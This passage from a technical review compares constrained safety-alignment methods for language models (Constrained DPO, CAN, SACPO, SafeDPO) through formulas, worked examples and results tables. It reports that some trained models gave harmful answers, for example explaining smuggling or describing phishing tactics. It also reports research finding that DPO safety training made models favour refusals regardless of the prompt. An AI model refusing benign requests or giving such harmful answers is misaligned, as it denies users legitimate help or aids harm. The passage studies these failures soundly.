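The model meets the limit even though a third of its answers are harmful. It differs from the starting model only in giving safe, helpful answers to some prompts the starting model refused.

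### Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a set of answer pairs and ready-made reward and cost models. They score every answer once and store the results. Each round of their method then has four steps:

1. Compute R − λ·C for both answers in each pair and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
2. Train the model with DPO on these new rankings.
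3. Sample four answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and average their costs.
4. Replace λ with λ + 0.04 × (average cost − limit).

The multiplier starts at 0.5. After 15 rounds, the researchers keep the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

The same answers are used in every round, but their rankings can change with λ. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.2, their combined scores are 2.2 and 1.4, so DPO learns to prefer the harmful answer. At λ = 0.5, the scores are 1 and 2, so DPO learns to prefer the safe one.

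In theory, the winner of each pair should be drawn at random with odds given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins, especially when the scores are close. Liu and colleagues always pick the higher-scoring answer because this takes less computation, but doing so discards the size of the gap between the scores. In the three-answer example, the harmful answer would win every comparison with the safe and helpful one when λ is below one third, and lose every one when λ is above it. With unlimited data, DPO would jump from one extreme to the other, and no value of λ would give the probabilities in the table. A real dataset softens the jump because different pairs switch at different values of λ.

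The experiments use BeaverTails, not PKU-SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues first tuned Llama-2-7B on all of BeaverTails, then ran Constrained DPO on 15,000 of its pairs with a cost limit of 0. To test the model, they sampled five answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with the same reward and cost models that had produced the training rankings.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost (standard deviation) |
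|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

During training, λ settled near 0.4, and Liu and colleagues call the model at that value the best for this limit. Its reward is almost four points higher than Beaver-v1's, and it stays just under the limit. However, the comparison with Safe RLHF is uneven because Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca-7B, while Constrained DPO started from a newer model already tuned on the same dataset.

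The last column suggests that the limit guarantees little. If costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the answers at λ = 0.4 would have a cost above zero, compared with 22% at λ = 1 and 13% for Beaver-v1. Real costs don't follow a bell curve exactly, but Liu and colleagues also observe that the λ = 0.4 model gives more harmful answers than the λ = 1 model. Asked in a test prompt how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model explained how to choose a route and hide the goods from customs.

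### The dual function

The Pennsylvania method, CAN ("constrained alignment via dualization"), avoids the repeated training (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*). The formula for π_λ specifies how the ideal model would reweight the reference model's answers, so one can estimate how safe the ideal model would be for any λ without training it.

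CAN expresses the limit as a margin b, the number of points by which the new model's average safety score must exceed the reference model's. Write g for the safety score and define

h(x, y) = g(x, y) − (average g of the reference model) − b

The model meets the limit when its average h is at least zero. Any shift in the scores that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so a margin makes sense even for scores without a meaningful zero. But a margin only compares the new model with the reference model, so a model could beat a very harmful reference by two points and still be harmful on average.

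For a given λ, the dual function D(λ) is the highest value that any model can reach on E[R] − β·KL + λ·E[h]. With a KL penalty, that highest value is β times the logarithm of Z, averaged over prompts. Writing Z as an average over the reference model's answers gives the closed form:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_{y∼π₀}[ exp((R(x, y) + λ·h(x, y))/β) ] ]

The right-hand side depends only on the reference model and the two scores. The multiplier for the constrained problem is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes D.

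Finding it is easy because D is convex, meaning that it never curves downward. To see why, hold one model fixed and vary λ. The value of that model is E[R] − β·KL plus λ times a constant, which is a straight line. Every possible model has such a line, and D follows whichever is highest at each λ. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward. (The printed proof has "minimum" where it should have "maximum"; the minimum of a set of lines would bend downward.)

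The slope of D at λ is the average h of the ideal model for that λ. If the slope is negative, the model falls short of the limit and λ should rise. The curvature is the variance of the safety score among the ideal model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. It cannot be negative, so D is convex. At its minimum, either the slope is zero and the model meets the limit exactly, or λ is zero because training on reward alone is already safe enough.

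In the three-answer example the reference model's average safety is 0, so a margin of 0 is the same as the limit used above, and

D(λ) = ln[(e^(2 − 2λ) + e^(1 + λ) + e^λ)/3]

D falls from 1.31 at λ = 0 to 1.08 at λ = 0.46, then rises back to 1.31 at λ = 1. Its slope is about −1 at λ = 0 and 0.73 at λ = 1.

### Estimating the multiplier from stored answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and sampled 128 answers to each from their reference model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They scored all 128,000 answers with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. To find the slope of D at a given λ, they weight each stored answer in proportion to exp((R + λ·g)/β), scale the weights to sum to one for each prompt, and take the weighted average of the safety scores. They average the results over prompts, then subtract the reference average and the margin b to get the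 slope. They then move λ downhill, reset it to zero if it turns negative, and repeat.

Each step is arithmetic on stored numbers. The researchers can also change the margin or β and find a new λ from the same answers.

The estimate is slightly biased because the logarithm of an average over 128 answers differs from the logarithm of the true average. Huang and colleagues found that λ stabilizes with about 600 prompts but is too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for large margins. A small sample may contain no very safe answer to a given prompt, so λ must be larger to reach the same average safety.

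The value of β makes this worse. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for training, and their algorithm uses the same value to calculate λ. An answer that scores one point higher than another then gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. For most prompts, the estimate will come close to picking the single best of the 128 answers. A true ideal model could also use better answers that are too rare to appear in the sample.

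### MoCAN and PeCAN

CAN comes in two versions. MoCAN, the model-based version, uses the reward and cost models throughout. After finding λ, it computes R + λ·g for both answers in a pair and samples the winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Constrained DPO simplifies this sampling step. MoCAN then trains the chatbot once with DPO on these artificial rankings.

PeCAN, the preference-based version, is for researchers who have ranked pairs but no scoring models. It first trains two separate models with DPO, π_r on the helpfulness rankings and π_g on the harmlessness rankings. As in the derivation of DPO, the change in an answer's log-probability during training reveals its score, apart from a shift that is the same for every answer to the prompt. PeCAN therefore uses

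s(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ·β·log(π_g(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

as the combined score. It finds λ with the same kind of calculation, re-ranks the pairs by s and trains a third model on the result. The unknown shifts cancel, as they would not with a fixed threshold. PeCAN makes no use of PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. It also needs three DPO runs, so the "one-shot" of the title applies only to the last stage.

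PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the experiments, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to the two preliminary models. On the test pairs, the log-probabilities from these models were less well calibrated than the Beaver models' scores. When a well-calibrated score gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer should win about 70% of the time.

### Predicted and achieved safety

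Huang and colleagues chose eight margins, calculated λ for each and trained a MoCAN model with it. They then generated two answers to each prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set and measured the gain in average safety over Alpaca-7B:

| λ | Predicted gain | Achieved gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
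| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was safer than predicted. At the three largest margins, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the target, so those models may narrowly miss their limits. The predictions are impressively accurate given that they are calculated before training. They are a weaker test of the theory, because with β at 0.1 they depend on the number of stored answers, and a sample larger than 128 could have given different predictions.

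The same cost model produced the predictions, the training rankings and the final scores, so the table shows only that DPO can reach a target on that model's scale. Huang and colleagues did not run this check for PeCAN, which has no safety model to make predictions with.

### Trade-off curves and their scorers

Huang and colleagues plotted one trade-off curve using the Beaver models as scorers. As λ rises, MoCAN's safety score goes up and its helpfulness score goes down.

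Two more curves, one for each version, are based on GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons of each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The safety comparisons used the prompts published by Dai and colleagues, while the helpfulness comparisons used everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. Each point therefore combines win rates from two different sets of prompts. A model that became less helpful only on sensitive but legitimate questions would lose little on the helpfulness axis.

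By these win rates, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness. It was compared with Beaver-v1 and models trained with DPO on only one of the two rankings, but not with Constrained DPO. A method that can produce a model for every λ also has an advantage over one represented by a single point. The later re-run of MoCAN and PeCAN by another group is a harder test.

The printed examples also show the limits of a high λ. When a user asked how to write a phishing email that seems to come from a trusted source, the MoCAN model with λ = 2 replied that this is illegal, then described what makes such emails convincing.

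### CAN's objection to Constrained DPO

Huang and colleagues object that Constrained DPO has to retrain the model every time it corrects λ, and that nothing in its update prevents λ from becoming negative.

The complaint about compute is sound, though nobody has measured the difference. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 training steps of 16 pairs in each of 15 rounds, so Constrained DPO could process up to 720,000 pairs. MoCAN makes three passes over about 27,000 pairs, or 81,000 in total, which is roughly a ninth of that maximum. CAN needs more sampling, with 128,000 answers generated at the start compared with 60,000 over Constrained DPO's 15 rounds, but it can reuse its answers for every new limit.

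Huang and colleagues report that each model took about 15 hours to train on one mid-range GPU, which they estimate is at least 25% faster than the earlier methods. The estimate cannot cover Constrained DPO, because Liu and colleagues never published a running time.

The complaint about the sign is also correct. Liu and colleagues define λ as non-negative, but their printed algorithm does not enforce it. This matters when the limit is so loose that training on reward alone already meets it. Suppose the limit on average cost in the three-answer example is 1.5. Training on reward alone gives an average cost of 1, so the correct λ is 0. If λ could go negative, the update would keep lowering it until it reached −0.31, where the average cost is exactly 1.5. The model would then give the harmful answer 83% of the time instead of 67%, because a negative λ rewards harm.

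λ almost certainly never became negative in the published experiment. Starting from λ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.04, the first update could reach zero only if the average cost were −12.5 or lower. Even the much stricter λ = 1 model averaged −9.47 on the test prompts, and λ settled near 0.4. The algorithm is wrong to omit the step that replaces negative values of λ with zero, but adding it would fix the error, and the omission gives no reason to doubt the reported rewards and costs.

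### The ideal model and the trained one

Retraining has the advantage that Constrained DPO measures the cost of the model it has actually trained. CAN chooses λ for an ideal model that can assign any probability to any answer. A neural network with 7 billion parameters may not be able to match that model, in which case the best λ for the network may be different. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) criticizes both approaches, because retraining for every update takes a lot of compute and the one-shot shortcut assumes an optimum that the network may not be able to reach.

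Some of CAN's developers came to a similar view. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that methods without iteration do not find the best model among those the network can represent. They returned to alternating between updating the model and updating the multiplier, and tested this method on PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They prove that it finds the best constrained model up to a gap that depends on how flexible the network is.

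Errors in the cost model's scores can also reduce CAN's safety gain. Huang and colleagues prove that the gain falls short of the margin by at most the cost model's typical error times a factor that grows as the new model moves away from the reference model. For a model that always gave the best of 128 reference answers, this factor would be about 6.4, so a typical error of one point could cancel every margin in the table above. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

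In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) object that CAN's proof assumes the truly best model also meets the limit according to the imperfect cost model, which is hard to verify. CAN's reward guarantee depends on this assumption, but its safety bound holds without it. Wei and colleagues also point out that Constrained DPO offers no guarantee for the model it returns.

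Their own method updates λ repeatedly but keeps it between a small positive minimum and a fixed maximum, which rules out the sign error. It estimates the current model's average cost without a cost model, by taking 1,024 answers that already have safety labels and reweighting each by how much more or less likely the current model is to give it. The updates started from a model trained with λ fixed at 2 and took less than an hour of extra training.

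## Stepwise alignment: SACPO

Constrained DPO and MoCAN combine helpfulness and safety into one score before training on it. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) show that two ordinary DPO runs can replace the combined score. Their method, SACPO, first trains a model on the helpfulness rankings, then trains the resulting model on the harmlessness rankings. Most of the team works at LY Corporation, and one member is at the University of Tsukuba and RIKEN.

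### Why two steps can replace one

Write g for the safety score, as before. For a given λ, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp([R(x, y) + λ·g(x, y)]/β) and rescales them. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the result is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) · exp(λ·g(x, y)/β)

Once scaled to add up to one, the first two factors are the ideal model after training on reward alone. Call that model π_r. The ideal constrained model is then

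π*(y|x) = π_r(y|x) · exp(g(x, y)/(β/λ)) / Y(x)

where Y(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the standard formula for an ideal model under a KL penalty, with three substitutions: π_r is the reference model, g is the score and β/λ is the weight on the penalty. DPO can therefore do the second step too. With k as the less harmful answer of a pair and h as the more harmful one, the loss is

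−E[log σ((β/λ)·log(π(k|x)/π_r(k|x)) − (β/λ)·log(π(h|x)/π_r(h|x)))]

A large λ makes the KL weight small, which lets the safety step change the helpful model more. As λ approaches zero, the KL weight grows without limit and the change shrinks to zero.

The proof depends on the penalty being the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). Other measures of distance between models don't lead to an exponential, so the two factors would not separate.

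In the three-answer example, β is 1 and a limit of 0 on average cost gives λ = 0.46, as calculated in the previous section. The KL weight for the safety step is 1/0.46, or about 2.17. That step multiplies the harmful answer's probability by e^(−0.92) and the other two by e^0.46:

| Answer | After the helpfulness step | Factor from the safety step | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
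| Harmful and detailed | 0.665 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.33 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.245 | 1.58 | 0.388 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.090 | 1.58 | 0.143 | 0.18 |

Joint training on R + λ·g gave the same final probabilities.

The order of the steps should not matter either, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Training for safety first changes the probabilities of the three answers from one third each to 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. The helpfulness step then multiplies them by 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after rescaling they are again 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. The results match only if each objective keeps its own KL weight, β for helpfulness and β/λ for safety, whichever comes first.

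Splitting the training has practical advantages. The two sets of rankings don't have to share any prompts, whereas Constrained DPO requires every answer to be scored on both objectives. A developer can also take an open model already trained for helpfulness and add only the safety step, or add a further step for each extra kind of harm. SACPO combines the objectives by starting the second run from the model the first run produced, so it doesn't need the third run that PeCAN uses to combine its two models.

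### What the error bounds assume

The theorem describes ideal models, which real training only approximates. Under several assumptions, Wachi and colleagues also prove limits on how much reward the trained model can lose and how far it can fall short on safety.

One condition is that some model exceeds the required safety by a clear margin, which is easy to satisfy because a model can refuse everything. This condition also caps λ at the reward, net of the KL penalty, that such a model loses, divided by its safety margin. In the three-answer example, a model that always refuses gives a cap of about 2.2, well above the true value of 0.46.

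The other assumptions are more demanding. The true reward and safety scores must be weighted sums of the same fixed features of a prompt and answer, with no score larger than some number B. Training must find the model that is exactly optimal for the scores estimated from the data. The safety bound also requires that model to meet the limit according to the estimated safety score.

Even then, the bounds are very loose. They grow with exp(2Γ/β), where Γ is the sum of the uncertainty in the reward, λ times the uncertainty in the safety score, and B times the error in λ. The experiments use β = 0.1 for the helpfulness step. If B is 1, an error of 0.5 in λ multiplies the bound by e^10, or about 22,000, although the scores only run from −1 to 1. The bounds therefore give no usable guarantee for the trained models. They indicate that errors matter more when β is small and when the data contain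 few answers like those the model will give.

### P-SACPO: averaging instead of searching

SACPO does not say which λ to use. Wachi and colleagues decided against adjusting it during training, because every change requires another training run and measurements of a language model's average safety are noisy. They offer a shortcut called P-SACPO. It trains a helpful model, gives a copy of it a safety step with a deliberately excessive λ, and then averages the parameters of the two:

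merged parameters = q · (safety-trained parameters) + (1 − q) · (helpful parameters)

Setting q to 0 gives the helpful model and setting it to 1 gives the heavily safety-trained one.

The formula for π* suggests why this might work. Averaging the two ideal models' log-probabilities and rescaling the result gives exactly the ideal model for an intermediate multiplier. If the model with the excessive multiplier has weight q and the helpful model has weight 1 − q, the new multiplier is q times the excessive one. In the three-answer example, mixing the helpful model with one trained at λ = 2 would need q = 0.23 to reproduce λ = 0.46. Averaging parameters only approximates averaging log-probabilities, but the approximation is close when the models differ only slightly, and these two models share a starting point.

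A developer can then try many values of q in the time it takes to generate and grade some answers. The grading is still necessary because the method provides no way to predict how safe a given mixture will be.

### The experiment

Wachi and colleagues started from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Dai and colleagues and trained on more than 30,000 preference records. Their conference poster lists the dataset version as PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Each step took about an hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

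The SACPO experiments used DPO for both steps, in both orders, and also tested two combinations of DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh et al., 2024). KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It uses the same implied score as DPO, r = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and compares it with ν, the average of r over the model's own answers, which equals β times the KL divergence. The loss is proportional to 1 − σ(r − ν) for a good answer and to 1 − σ(ν − r) for a bad one, so training pushes r above ν for good answers and below ν for bad ones. KTO looks like a natural choice for the safety step because PKU-SafeRLHF has a safety label on every answer.

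GPT-4 scored each model's answers against those of the starting model. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on Dai and colleagues' 83 red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke unsafe answers. Dai and colleagues had tested both qualities on red-team prompts. Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts because a judge tends to rate safe answers to dangerous questions as helpful too. In early trials, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety as more helpful than the researchers did. They also note that most real requests are benign.

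The separation is incomplete, because GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness, adapted from those of Dai and colleagues, still give credit for helpfulness.

The table gives selected win rates against Alpaca-7B. When helpfulness was aligned first, that step used a KL weight of 0.1, so second-step weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01 correspond to λ = 1, 2, 4 and 10.

| Training | KL weight in second step | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
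|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO for safety only | – | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| | 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| | 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| | 0.01 | 59.5% | 85.6% |
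| DPO for helpfulness, then KTO for safety | 0.1 | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| | 0.01 | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| DPO for safety, then DPO for helpfulness | 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.5 | – | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | – | 76.4% | 76.8% |

SACPO's best models clearly beat Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model trained under the same conditions. With DPO for both steps and a second-step weight of 0.025, SACPO leads by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. However, the model trained only for safety also does slightly better than Beaver-v1 on helpfulness and much better on harmlessness. Much of SACPO's lead may therefore come from DPO or better-chosen settings rather than from training in two steps. Judging by the difference between the 0.025 model and the safety-only one, the helpfulness step adds about 8 points of helpfulness and barely changes harmlessness.

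None of these models had to meet a limit. The experiment sweeps λ and plots the results, as Dai and colleagues did with their fixed weights, so it measures the trade-off SACPO achieves but does not test whether the method can satisfy a constraint.

P-SACPO with q = 0.75 is one of the most balanced models in the study. It beats the two-step DPO models with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues report that P-SACPO also does better than simply averaging a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model. This holds for the safer mixtures, where the best simple average reached 69.4% on helpfulness and 69.0% on harmlessness. At the helpful end, the simple average was ahead, with 81.6% and 58.8% against 79.8% and 54.5% for P-SACPO with q = 0.25.

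### The failure of KTO as a safety step

KTO worked well for helpfulness but badly for safety. The KTO safety step started from a DPO model with a harmlessness win rate of 49.0%. It raised that rate to 53.0% at best and lowered helpfulness by between 13 and 31 points. Weakening the KL penalty should have made the model safer, but with the penalty at 0.01, the model was less harmless than before the step.

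The stepwise theorem does not predict this, since it allows the second step to use any method that reaches the ideal model. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training but do not establish why.

Later evidence suggests that this is too general. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, found that KTO made models safer, particularly after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. But training was unstable, with oscillating rewards and a sudden spike in the KL divergence. KTO uses that divergence to set the threshold ν, so a spike shifts the target for every answer at once. The same could have happened to SACPO's models, especially with a weak KL penalty, but nobody has checked.

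### Does the order matter?

Wachi and colleagues conclude that aligning for helpfulness first or safety first gives broadly comparable models, except when safety comes first and the second-step weight is 0.01. That model was less helpful than Alpaca-7B, winning only 42.8% of helpfulness comparisons. They suggest that the network may be unable to represent the ideal model or that DPO may not have found it.

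The KL weights make this a poor test of whether the order of the steps matters. When safety came first, the researchers used a weight of 0.01 for the safety step and applied the listed weight to helpfulness. The failed model therefore had a weight of 0.01 in both steps, while the helpfulness-first model listed at 0.01 had a weight of 0.1 for helpfulness. The theory does not imply that these two models should match.

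In theory, training for helpfulness at 0.1 and then safety at 0.01 should match training in the reverse order with the same settings. Those two models scored 62.7% and 67.2% on helpfulness, and 79.3% and 80.7% on harmlessness. (The published table gives the second model's helpfulness setting as 0.05, but the list of settings shows that it must be 0.1.) With so few test prompts, chance could easily explain gaps of this size.

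The failed model still poses a different problem for the theory. Its helpfulness step started from a model that won 60.5% of helpfulness comparisons and made it worse. The weak penalties are the most likely cause. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) followed up on SACPO's safety step in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* and found that a very small KL weight combined with long training sometimes produced corrupted text.

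A cleaner test of order came two years after SACPO. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF with two DPO steps in both orders, using the same training settings for both objectives. They took held-out pairs and counted how often training had widened the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, where 50% means no overall change:

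| Order | Helpfulness after step 1 | Harmlessness after step 1 | Helpfulness after step 2 | Harmlessness after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness first | 51.4% | 95.6% | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| Helpfulness first | 67.3% | 73.5% | 57.4% | 95.4% |

Bhandari and colleagues emphasize how the second training step affects what the model learned in the first. Harmlessness persisted through later helpfulness training, while helpfulness fell by about 10 points when harmlessness training came second. But the two orders end within about a point of each other on both measures, as SACPO's theorem predicts. The drop in helpfulness therefore looks more like a result of combining two objectives that conflict on some pairs than like forgetting. However, the test only scores existing answers, and two models that rank those answers similarly could still write different ones.

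### What the significance tests cover

For their significance tests, Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every answer three times. The standard deviation of the win rates was at most 1.5 points, except for the failed safety-first model, whose harmlessness score varied by 7.4 points. They describe their main claims as statistically supported.

These figures show only that GPT-4 grades consistently. They do not cover differences between training runs, or the larger uncertainty from testing on 83 and 129 prompts. The advantage over Beaver-v1 and the failure of KTO are probably large enough to hold despite both, but the ranking of neighboring settings, such as 0.025 and 0.01, may not hold.

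### Gaps in safety and needless refusals

Tran and colleagues, several of whom developed SACPO, criticized the evaluations of SACPO, Safe RLHF and CAN for judging safety by comparison with a weak model. They retested SACPO and the Beaver models on 4,488 red-team prompts, 68 from each of 66 categories, and used automatic classifiers to label each answer safe or unsafe. The models were safer overall than Alpaca-7B but did poorly in some categories, especially adult content. Only Beaver-v2 was adequately safe in every category, but it was less helpful than the starting model.

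Reducing β/λ made SACPO safer on adult content but often less helpful. Tran and colleagues also cleaned the data by deleting 577 pairs, out of 26,872, in which a classifier rated the preferred answer as clearly less safe than the rejected one. Training on the rest under the same settings produced noticeably safer models, but they mostly lay on the same trade-off curve between helpfulness and safety as before.

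Part of the lost helpfulness comes from a general tendency to refuse. The researchers gave the models prompts made of random tokens and compared the scores for each possible next token before and after the safety step. Scores rose sharply for tokens that typically begin a refusal or an empty answer such as "None", and they rose more when β/λ was smaller. An ideal safety step would not change the scores on these prompts, since no answer to random text is safer than another. DPO instead trained the models to favor refusals regardless of the question. Removing nearly 2,000 training samples that began with such words did not fix this.

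Their remedy needs no further training. They average the shift over 500 random examples at each of the first 20 token positions of an answer, and subtract these averages when the model generates text. For a model with β/λ = 0.025, this raised the helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high.

Pandit and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared SACPO with their own CS-RLHF on their 1,172 test prompts, which favor CS-RLHF. SACPO gave 922 safe answers and CS-RLHF gave 919, but SACPO's average helpfulness score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for CS-RLHF. SACPO is still a common baseline, and *BSO* (2026) includes it in tests on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with much newer starting models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B.

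## SafeDPO and other methods that use safety labels directly

All the methods described so far limit the average cost of a model's answers. Dai and colleagues had started from a stricter rule, that no answer may be harmful, and *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to it. The paper shows that a single DPO run can aim for this rule if the safety labels first determine which answer in each pair is treated as preferred. SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or harmlessness rankings.

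### From the strict rule to relabelled pairs

Kim and colleagues replace the reward with one that equals R(x, y) for a safe answer and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty becomes

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

where Z(x) now adds up over the safe answers only. In the three-answer example, the two safe answers have exponentials of 2.72 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

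| Answer | Reward | Probability with a limit of 0 on average cost | Probability under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Average reward falls from 1.15 to 0.73, which is the price of ruling out the harmful answer.

Raising λ without limit would give the same model here, but only because both safe answers have the same safety score. If the refusal scored 3 and the helpful answer 1, a very large λ would put almost all the probability on the refusal. The strict rule doesn't depend on how safe a safe answer is, so it would still split the probability 73 to 27 in favor of the helpful one.

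The rule can only work if the reference model has some chance of answering every prompt safely. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a model can always refuse. Their proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty M on every unsafe answer and lets M grow. If the reference model answers safely with probability at least δ on every prompt, the chance of an unsafe answer stays below ε when

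M ≥ (range of rewards) + β·log((1 − δ)/δ) + β·log((1 − ε)/ε)

In the toy case, δ is two thirds, and the formula gives a penalty of 5.9 to keep the harmful answer below 1%, though 5.3 would be enough.

To train with DPO, Kim and colleagues work out how people would rank each pair if they followed the new reward. The Bradley-Terry formula depends on the gap between two rewards, which leaves three cases:

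- If both answers are safe, the gap is the same as before, so the helpfulness ranking stands.
- If only one is safe, the gap is infinite and the safe answer always wins. The pair stays as it is if annotators found the safe answer more helpful. Otherwise the two answers swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the gap is infinity minus infinity, which has no value. The ideal model gives neither answer, so Kim and colleagues drop the pair.

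SafeDPO swaps the preference order in the serial-killer pair from Safe RLHF, because the refusal is safe but the planning advice was labeled more helpful. It discards the pair with two phishing plans because both are unsafe.

Dropping pairs may remove a lot of data. If pairs with two unsafe answers are as common in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K as in the first round of Safe RLHF, SafeDPO trains on little more than half of the dataset and gets no direct training signal from prompts whose stored answers were all harmful.

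### The safety margin

SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Let a be the preferred answer after any swap, b the other one, and

u = β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))

Let m be 1 if b is unsafe and 0 if both answers are safe. Then

SafeDPO loss = −E[log σ(u − m·Δ)]

With Δ = 0, this is ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs. A positive Δ makes the gradient on safe-unsafe pairs larger and keeps it large for longer, because each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(Δ − u). At the start of training, u = 0 and the weight is 0.5 without a margin and almost 1 with Δ = 10. By u = 5, the weight has dropped to 0.007 without a margin but is still 0.993 with Δ = 10. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.1, so at u = 5 the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one have already grown by a factor of e^50. With Δ = 10, the weight doesn't fall to half its maximum until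 u = 10, when the odds have grown by a factor of e^100.

The SafeDPO paper proves that the margin Δ leaves the optimum unchanged. For a safe-unsafe pair, the loss keeps falling as u rises, whatever the value of Δ, so the minimum is always at u = ∞, where the unsafe answer has probability zero.

However, the proof relies on a limit at infinity that no finite training run reaches, so it does not imply that models trained with different margins will behave alike. It also assumes that training can set each answer's probability independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every pair, and a larger margin gives more influence over those parameters to safe-unsafe pairs and less to the pairs that train helpfulness. Kim and colleagues found that Δ = 50 made the model less helpful, and they recommend values up to 10. At Δ = 50, the gradient weight on safe-unsafe pairs stays near its maximum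 throughout training, which amounts to simply suppressing unsafe text, a method known to produce garbled output.

### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K

Kim and colleagues first tuned Alpaca-7B on the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained SafeDPO and several baselines from that model. They scored one answer to each of about 800 test prompts with the unified Beaver reward and cost models. They counted an answer as harmless if its cost was zero or less, and rescaled helpfulness so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO on the helpfulness rankings scores 10.

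SafeDPO had a harmless ratio of 97.24% and a helpfulness score of 4.86, against 38.6% and 10.00 for helpfulness-only DPO. To find out what made the answers more harmless, the researchers tried removing every pair whose more helpful answer was unsafe, and added the margin term to each version of DPO. The table gives the harmless ratio, then helpfulness.

| Training pairs | No margin | Margin of 10 |
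|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rankings | 38.6% / 10.00 | 51.63% / 9.18 |
| Helpfulness rankings, unsafe winners removed | 50.5% / 9.04 | 62.13% / 8.82 |
| Harmlessness rankings | 76.82% / 1.04 | 93.88% / 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.24% / 4.86 |

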